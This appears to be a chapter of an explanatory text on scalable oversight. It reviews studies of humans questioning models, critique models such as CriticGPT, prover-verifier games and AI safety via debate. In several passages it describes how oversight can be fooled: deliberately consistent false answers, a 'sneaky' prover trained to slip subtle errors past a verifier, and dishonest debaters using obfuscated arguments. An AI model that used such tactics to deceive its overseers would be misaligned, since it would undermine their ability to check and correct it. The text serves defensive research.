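The participants' notes show that they often cross-examined the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before they asked the main question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

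Bowman and colleagues took the result as a sign that researchers can usefully study scalable oversight with existing models, but they did not conclude that conversation would be enough to oversee more capable ones. Participants sometimes believed false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them. They also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. This seems to have taught them little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Leaving out the two strongest participants also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

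The confidence results are less encouraging than the accuracy results. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 were wrong, out of roughly 22 wrong answers on the whole test, so most of the errors that remained after the conversations were made with near certainty. Part of this overconfidence comes from the formula, which multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they had reached their answers independently, when they had all consulted the same model.

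### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, examined the transcripts of these conversations. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they got an MMLU question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they asked the model nothing. The gap was wider in Bowman and colleagues' replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 turns against 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right, even though resetting was one of their ways of catching contradictions. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

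If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, we might expect more cross-examination to be associated with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU came from people simply answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

Suppose someone has to answer 1,000 questions with two options each. They know 30% of the answers and guess the rest, so alone they get 300 + 350 = 650 right. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the 300 they know and copies the model on the other 700, they get 300 + 525 = 825 right, or 82.5%, which is better than either would score alone.

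The conversation doesn't help the person catch any of the model's 250 wrong answers. They reject 75 because those answers contradict something they already knew, and they approve the other 175, a false positive rate of 70%.

If k is the share of answers that the person knows and m is the model's accuracy, the pair gets

k + (1 − k) × m

of the answers right, which is k × (1 − m) more than the model alone. In the example, the gain is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percentage points. If the person knows 5% of the answers and the model is right 95% of the time, it is 0.05 × 0.05, or a quarter of a point, and the person approves 95% of the model's errors. The strategy therefore stops helping when the model knows far more than the overseer, which is the case that scalable oversight is for.

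The same formula comes close to the actual MMLU result. With four options, a person who knows nothing gets 25% right by guessing, so an unaided score of 57.2% would mean that participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they deferred on the others to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, compared with the 75.4% they actually scored.

The match is probably partly luck. The model may well have done worse on the questions that people didn't know, since some questions are hard for everyone. If so, deferring would have earned less than 75.6%, and participants must have made up the difference some other way, perhaps by questioning the model. Question difficulty could also explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers, because a hard question leads to a longer conversation and more mistakes even if the conversation helps. The transcripts show that participants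 could have reached Bowman and colleagues' result without any skill at catching errors, but they don't show that participants lacked that skill.

In QuALITY, participants answered questions about stories they hadn't read, so they couldn't rely on memory. Recchia and colleagues think this is why the pattern was missing there. Participants did have the text, so when the model quoted a line, they could find it and read what came before and after. Conversation may help most when it directs an overseer to evidence they can check.

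### Two experiments on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues tested whether talking to a model helps people who know almost none of the answers. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. On their own, participants got 55% right, slightly better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told them was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly before the experiment, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, so participants would have scored 75% by simply accepting those answers.

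The instructions included the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, such as resets and questions about specific facts. Even so, people who only talked to the model got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% the model got alone. Another group first read two short arguments by the model, one for each option. They got 73% right, not significantly different from the model's score, and their gain did not differ significantly from the other group's.

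The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to their questions, or both. The rest included slips, one participant who already knew the answer, and one who broke the rules by looking it up.

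Questioning the model exposed about one in five of its errors. But participants' overall accuracy was 71%, which means they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, more than they gained by catching errors. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also lost accuracy by overruling the model. A non-expert who becomes more suspicious may catch more errors and still do worse overall, unless they mainly doubt the model's wrong answers.

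Reading both arguments may have helped people catch the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who had read them were more accurate than people who hadn't, and they moved less towards its answer in general. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative but worth following up. Experiments that give human judges a full debate over several turns are a better test of the idea.

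Looking for contradictions also helps only if the model contradicts itself. GPT-3.5 often gave different answers when asked the same question in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model that is consistently wrong, or that deliberately keeps its false answers consistent, would pass the same cross-examination.

Participants in this experiment had a median of seven minutes per question and no access to the web. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each in the same four areas, spending about 20 minutes per question. Participants first gave their own view, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. They then searched the web, without other AI tools, and gave a final probability.

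Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item, for example, was to choose the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." According to GPT-4, the two options differed in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The first step in its guidance was to look up both words.

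GPT-4's guidance made no significant difference. People who had it got 73% right and people who didn't got 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, the guidance group did slightly worse. That gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, but they had also changed the instructions, so the payment may not be the reason. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its guidance likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better set of research questions might have helped.

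More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer and found nothing. One wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Searching for a contradiction and finding none can be a good reason to become slightly more confident. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would turn up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers but never for a right one. If they find nothing, they should now be 79% sure. If they find a contradiction, their confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over wrong answers, their confidence should fall from 75% to about 63%. Because the participants' average went up, they must have misread what they found, given too much weight to finding nothing, or relied on misleading sources.

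Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They think people may have counted support for any part of an explanation as support for its conclusion. For example, an explanation of a legal answer can describe a rule of evidence correctly but apply it wrongly. Someone who looks up the rule will find that it is real, just as the quotation in Teena's story was real but came from the wrong scene.

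But lack of skill could produce the same result. Separating the two explanations requires people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. The researchers recruited ten such people, outside the random assignment, and they averaged 73%, the same as everyone else. Their scores varied much more. Two got about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Reading the answer first may pull everyone towards the model's accuracy, which helps poor researchers and holds back good ones, but ten people are too few to establish that.

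These experiments tested only simple methods on questions with two options, and Recchia and colleagues say the results provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. Experts, or people using a stronger procedure, might be less prone to the bias. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges beat open consultancy with a leading model.

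### When people and AI do better together

Recchia and colleagues' participants were in a common position. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

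When people were better than the AI on their own, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel figures are very close to those in Recchia and colleagues' study of conversations with GPT-3.5, where people alone got 55% right, the model 75% and the two together 69%.

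This is discouraging for oversight, since the overseer is by definition weaker than the AI. But the studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, so many of them involved systems that people couldn't question. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an overseer does when accepting or rejecting an answer. Tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

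Explanations from the AI made no difference on average, but this average may combine two opposite effects. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026). Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When participants received explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants received both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had deliberately varied this feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

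This feedback could help explain why Bowman and colleagues' participants, who saw the right answer after every question, did so much better than Recchia and colleagues' participants, who didn't. But those who saw the answers improved only slightly over 100 questions, which counts against this explanation unless they learned most of what they needed in the first few. An overseer can also get such feedback only on questions that somebody can already answer. Bowman and colleagues suggested letting participants practise on one task and then testing them on another. However, what people learn about one model might not apply to the next. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic, which would be poor advice for overseeing a model from 2026.

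## Can smaller steps and written critiques expose errors?

An overseer who questions a model has to work out where its answer might be wrong before checking it. Once someone points to the right place, checking can be quick. Teena's reader, for example, needed only the dinner scene. Researchers have therefore trained models to help find errors, either by splitting a long task into parts that people can judge or by writing out the faults in an answer.

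*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a general procedure of this kind, called recursive reward modelling. It repeats ordinary training on human approval, with more help for the overseer each round.

1. People judge a model's work on a task they can evaluate unaided. Developers use those judgements to train an assistant.
2. People use the assistant to evaluate work on a harder task. Developers train a new model on these assisted judgements.
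3. The new model becomes the assistant for a harder task still, and the process repeats.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Rating its work directly would mean reading a whole novel for every rating. Developers could first train assistants to summarise a plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. Most educated people can judge that kind of work. The overseer would then rate each novel using the assistants' reports.

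A month earlier, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, had proposed a similar method called iterated amplification. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, and they tested it on algorithmic tasks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate their joint answers, and the person then works with the improved model. In this version the model learns from answers, whereas in recursive reward modelling it learns from judgements of answers, so the person and assistant only have to recognise good work, not produce it.

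Judging work instead of producing it helps an overseer only if judging is easier. Leike and colleagues assume that it is for many tasks. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a computer an enormous amount of time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer "yes" takes as much knowledge as giving it. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a longer explanation can simply make people more confident, so an explanation helps only if the overseer can find any false step in it.

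The assistants also have to cover every aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether a plot is original, the novelist model can copy one from another book without losing any reward.

### How a fault moves upward

Leike and colleagues left open whether an early assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as the process repeats. To see how they could grow, suppose developers want to use a model to judge whether a drug is safe from a 300-page report on its trial. They start by training an assistant to summarise single pages. The raters have a minute per page and prefer summaries that read smoothly, so the assistant learns to leave out awkward details. One page mentions three patients with liver damage that the doctors could not explain. The assistant leaves this out of its summary and writes that most patients tolerated the drug well, which is true.

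The developers then train a second model to write verdicts on drugs, and raters check each verdict against the page summaries. One verdict warns of liver damage. The raters find nothing about livers in the summaries, conclude that the model made the warning up, and give the verdict a low rating. Another verdict calls the drug safe, agrees with every summary, and gets a high rating. The raters' careful checking makes things worse because the summaries are faulty. The second model has read the whole report, but it learns to leave out the liver damage. If it later helps people compare several drugs, they will have even less chance of hearing about the problem.

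Raters could catch this by opening a few of the original pages. Leike and colleagues also suggest using several assistants, or training assistants to look for such mistakes. Using several would help less if the same hurried raters had trained them all, because the assistants would probably drop the same details.

### Summarising books piece by piece

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried the step-by-step approach on whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of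 two that it had written.

This saved a great deal of work. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Together, that was over 50 times as long as a single small task took.

To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. But the model's summaries often read like lists of events and were, on average, much worse than human ones.

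Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. During training, raters compared each summary only with the text the model had just been given. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a rater could give full marks to an accurate summary of a false one. For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model had too little context to tell and summarized this as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would have no reason to doubt that summary.

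Omissions accumulate as well. A typical book needed four rounds of summarising. If each round kept an important detail 90% of the time, the detail would reach the final summary only 66% of the time. Some themes may be lost in the first round. Resentment between two characters can build through dozens of small remarks, none of which is important enough for a chapter summary.

More training at the upper levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The final model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug, but they found that raters agreed with one another less when working from less coherent summaries.

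Wu and colleagues think it might have been better to let raters use the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong. They did not try this, partly because the model could read only a short passage at a time. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, which should prevent mistakes like the marriage proposal. But an overseer without time to read the novel would still need to know which pages to check.

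### Critiques of summaries

A written critique can help a reader find an error in a model's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story about the unusual habits of "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is actually set in a video game. A reader who has seen the critique can check it in seconds, because the end of the story names the king as Minecraft Steve.

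In the main experiment, people wrote down every fault they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the source as they needed. Some also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. When the model had written the summary, they found a fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people without critiques. They also gave these summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

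People might have reported more faults and given lower ratings simply because they accepted false criticisms. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. These writers later checked whether others had found the flaw and whether the other criticisms those people made were valid.

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
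|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With critiques, people found more real faults, and the share of false criticisms hardly changed. This is good evidence that critiques can expose errors someone has tried to hide. But people who had critiques still missed the planted flaw more than half the time. These figures also don't give a false positive rate, because someone can miss the planted flaw and still reject the summary for another reason.

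The task also favoured critiques because everyone knew they were looking for faults, whereas training on approval more often requires a choice between two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment with comparisons but found it harder to work with. Their texts were short enough for people to evaluate a summary in about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people could not judge on their own.

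### Faults a model can detect but not explain

A critic is less useful if it can detect a bad answer but cannot explain what is wrong with it. To look for this gap, Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write answers, predict whether an answer contains a flaw, and write critiques. The model wrote two answers to each question. The researchers chose between them once using the model's predictions and once using its critiques, after people had judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was.

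On summaries, choosing answers by the model's predictions gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about as large for bigger models as for smaller ones. If the critiques had conveyed everything behind the predictions, the choices should have been equally good, so an overseer who reads only the critiques gets less information than the model has.

The gap depended on the task. It also appeared in a logic puzzle where the model had to make every part of a formula true and a critique had to name a false part. But in six-digit addition and reading comprehension, critiques led to better choices than predictions did. One reason may be that a program that knew the right answers checked each critique in these artificial tasks, which gave the critique method a little outside help.

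A gap can have causes other than a model hiding something. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have more faults. That would help it to predict a flaw without identifying it, and an overseer could do little with such a prediction. It would be more serious if a model had found a specific error but could not describe it in terms the overseer understands. Training on approval could make that worse, because raters might reject a correct objection that they can't follow.

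### OpenAI's code critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer programs rather than summaries. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record the bugs they had added. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, with RLHF.

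Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could check whether a critique had found it, however well the critique was written. They also agreed with one another more than they did about code with no known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse in automatic tests. This supports the idea that the first assistant in a chain needs reliable judgements to learn from.

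One of the programs that CriticGPT reviewed was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT identified a real security flaw, which is that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else. A programmer can easily dismiss the second criticism, but someone who doesn't know the language may find both equally convincing.

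CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge.

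On naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred reviews written by people with CriticGPT's help to those written by people alone 60% of the time. People using CriticGPT caught no more errors than CriticGPT alone, but they removed many of its bad comments. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone.

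Invented bugs can cancel out much of a critic's benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A critic finds 16 of them but also reports a serious bug in 24 of the 80 sound programs. The table compares three ways an overseer could respond to the critic's reports.

| Overseer's response | Wrong programs approved | Sound programs rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
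| Believes every report | 4 | 24 | 72 |
| Checks the reports and dismisses 18 of the false ones | 4 | 6 | 90 |

An overseer who trusts the critic lowers the false positive rate from 100% to 20% but makes more mistakes overall. The critic is clearly useful only to an overseer who can check its reports, for example by running the program on an input that supposedly breaks it.

McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in CriticGPT, whose longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. They built a search method that adjusts this balance, but they don't know which balance would produce the best training data because running the full training with each setting would have cost too much.

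They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". Most of these were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When other people rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Some of this difference probably comes from CriticGPT picking out the worse answers, and some from people noticing more once they had read the critique. There was no answer key, so a convincing but false critique could have persuaded some reviewers.

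McAleese and colleagues also ran a test with an answer key. They paired solutions to hard programming problems so that one passed all the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether critiques help people reject a convincing error, and it is discouraging. But the test used an early version of the critic, which wrote only one critique per solution. The researchers had drawn many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs this difficult, and they suspect the critic needed similar computing power to find the faults.

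In the same study, McAleese and colleagues trained other models to predict only whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no prediction can therefore miss faults that a similar model can describe, so the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured between the two abilities does not fully capture a model's knowledge.

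Later work has found more benefit from critiques when the judge is a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a single critique gave model judges most of the benefit of a full debate. With human judges, the closest recent comparison is Recchia and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which GPT-4's research questions did not make people more accurate. Those questions suggested how to check an answer but did not say what was wrong with it, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier studies of critiques. But that experiment and the programming test both measured whether people reached the right verdict, and neither found a clear benefit. The evidence that critiques help people notice more faults is stronger than the evidence that they help people choose the right answer. Both discouraging results come from GPT-4 models, and the much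 stronger models of 2026 might write better critiques.

Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues also did not complete the second step of recursive reward modelling. Each group trained an assistant and showed that it helped people find faults, but neither trained a new model on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues note that doing so might work less well than hoped, because a critic can remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own, which the new model could learn to exploit.

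### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A critic looks for faults in an answer that another model has written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the answers themselves easier to check. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Such a reward removes the incentive to mislead but does not encourage clarity. The model became much better at maths, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

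Their alternative uses two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover should get a high score with a correct solution in its helpful role and with a wrong solution in its sneaky role.

Training happens in rounds. In each round, the researchers first use an answer key to train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, then train the prover in both roles against that verifier. Both models restart from their original state in the next round, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from earlier provers. The verifier learns to recognize the earlier misleading solutions, so the sneaky prover has to produce more convincing ones.

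The prover's reward depends on how its solution scores relative to its other attempts at the same problem in the same role. In the table, s is the verifier's score minus the average.

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | +s | −s |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution still loses a point if the verifier rates it less convincing than average. This pushes the prover to write solutions that a weaker model can follow. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first and convincingness second, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

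Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one problem from a late round, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the area correctly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, then rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct figure is 2.875, so they need three gallons, or $75 each. Every other step follows sensibly from the one before.

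Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions by the helpful prover, again with 45 seconds each and without a calculator or scratch paper. After removing four people who did no better than chance, they had nearly 16,000 judgements. People judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly as the prover's training progressed. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The trained prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They think developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation.

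The wrong solutions in this test came from a prover meant to give correct answers. The evidence on deliberate deception is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each of the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell as training progressed. They saw solutions from the training rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the result holds, an overseer would need to know that a model had been trained in the helpful role, because the same training can produce more convincing errors. Developers could still use those errors to train critics without paying people to insert bugs by hand.

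The verifier also has to be the right size. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for those runs.

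People probably failed to judge some of these solutions because they lacked time, since most adults could check school maths with a pencil and a few minutes. Clearer writing helps when time is short, but it may not help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to follow even a clear solution. The method also needs an answer key for every training problem, both to train the verifier and to check the prover's answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would keep writing checkable solutions in subjects without them, but they trained and tested theirs on only one set of school maths problems.

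## Why might debate favour the truth, and where does the argument fail?

Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key for every training problem. Debate is an attempt to do without one by rewarding a second model for exposing the first model's errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins. Developers train a model by having it play against copies of itself, much as AI systems have learned chess and Go. After training, the model can just give its opening answer, so users don't need to watch a debate.

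The agents choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, whereas in a courtroom or debating contest someone usually has to defend the weaker side. One exposed flaw is also enough for an agent to lose, however good its other arguments sound.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must answer every objection, so the opponent only has to find one that the liar can't answer. If the claim is true, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own). They don't treat the claim as obvious. It may be true for some questions and judges but not others, and only experiments can settle which.

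"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each statement and changed sides each time, so the debate stops only when an agent can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

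The agents never discuss the beaches, or how warm Alaska is in summer. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points, objections and replies, and the debate follows a single branch. One branch can be enough because the agents choose it. If Alice had known a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so when her best objection fails, the judge has some reason to discount the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

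### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

The holiday debate ends with a claim about passports that the judge could look up. A counting problem, also from Irving and colleagues, shows more exactly how a debate narrows a dispute. In a small version, the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. At least one figure must be wrong, so Bob picks a half where she is wrong, and Alice has to split it again.

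| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob picks 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four additions and tested one number. For a range of about a million numbers, Alice would have to make 20 splits instead of four, but the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had said six and split every range truthfully, Bob would have found no false claim to challenge.

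### What the PSPACE theorem covers

Irving and colleagues generalise this by idealising the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such an algorithm can solve alone make up the class P. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also settle problems in the class NP, such as whether any route visits every point in a network exactly once.

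Debate adds objections. After one proposal and one objection, Alice wins if there is a statement x that the judge accepts whatever Bob says in reply. With more rounds, the condition for her to win becomes

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, Alice makes the even-numbered statements, Bob makes the odd-numbered ones, and H is the judge's verdict. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so some of them could take longer than the age of the universe to work through directly. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and exact counts of primes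 in enormous ranges.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem is useful because it shows that, in principle, debate can let a judge decide correctly on questions beyond its own ability. It doesn't show that people are good enough judges, or that training would find the perfect strategies.

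Irving and colleagues' one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each picture, chosen by two agents trying to convince it. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't falsify them. Irving and colleagues think debate needs some evidence of this kind. Two agents can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' experiments similarly gave the judge evidence that the agents couldn't falsify.

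### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the counting debate because he knew which half of each range was wrong. Ten such choices would let him narrow a 1,000-step argument to the one flawed step, but if he had to guess each time, he would find it in about one in a thousand debates.

Human debaters ran into this problem before AI debaters did. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving describes experiments that Beth Barnes ran after he hired her at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes would find a way for dishonest debaters to win, change the rules to prevent it, and try again. Eventually she found a strategy that she couldn't prevent, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument for a wrong answer and neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater might say that the argument had a flaw,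 but couldn't say where it was. Barnes and Paul Christiano described these as obfuscated arguments in 2020.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. One is wrong, but neither she nor Bob knows which, because properly checking a step takes a day in a laboratory and they have time to check only one. If Bob picks a step at random, the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and has no reason to reject the argument.

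A debater may have good grounds for thinking that an opponent's long argument contains a mistake, even if he can't find it. But he could make the same objection to any long argument, including a sound one. If judges accept the objection, nobody can win with a long argument. If they reject it, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument too long to check. Refuting a lie is then harder than telling one, whereas debate needs it to be easier.

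Irving expects obfuscated arguments to be a problem for debate and for any other method in which a model helps to supervise itself, if the model finds the evidence for a claim easier to produce than the evidence against it. In an online comment, he calls most experiments since 2020 too "underpowered" to detect the problem and hopes for datasets designed to look for it. In the interview, he says that the accuracy of models arguing back and forth decays after a few turns, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. So if short debates between today's models show no obfuscated arguments, this is little evidence about longer debates between stronger models.

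### Debaters with limited computing power

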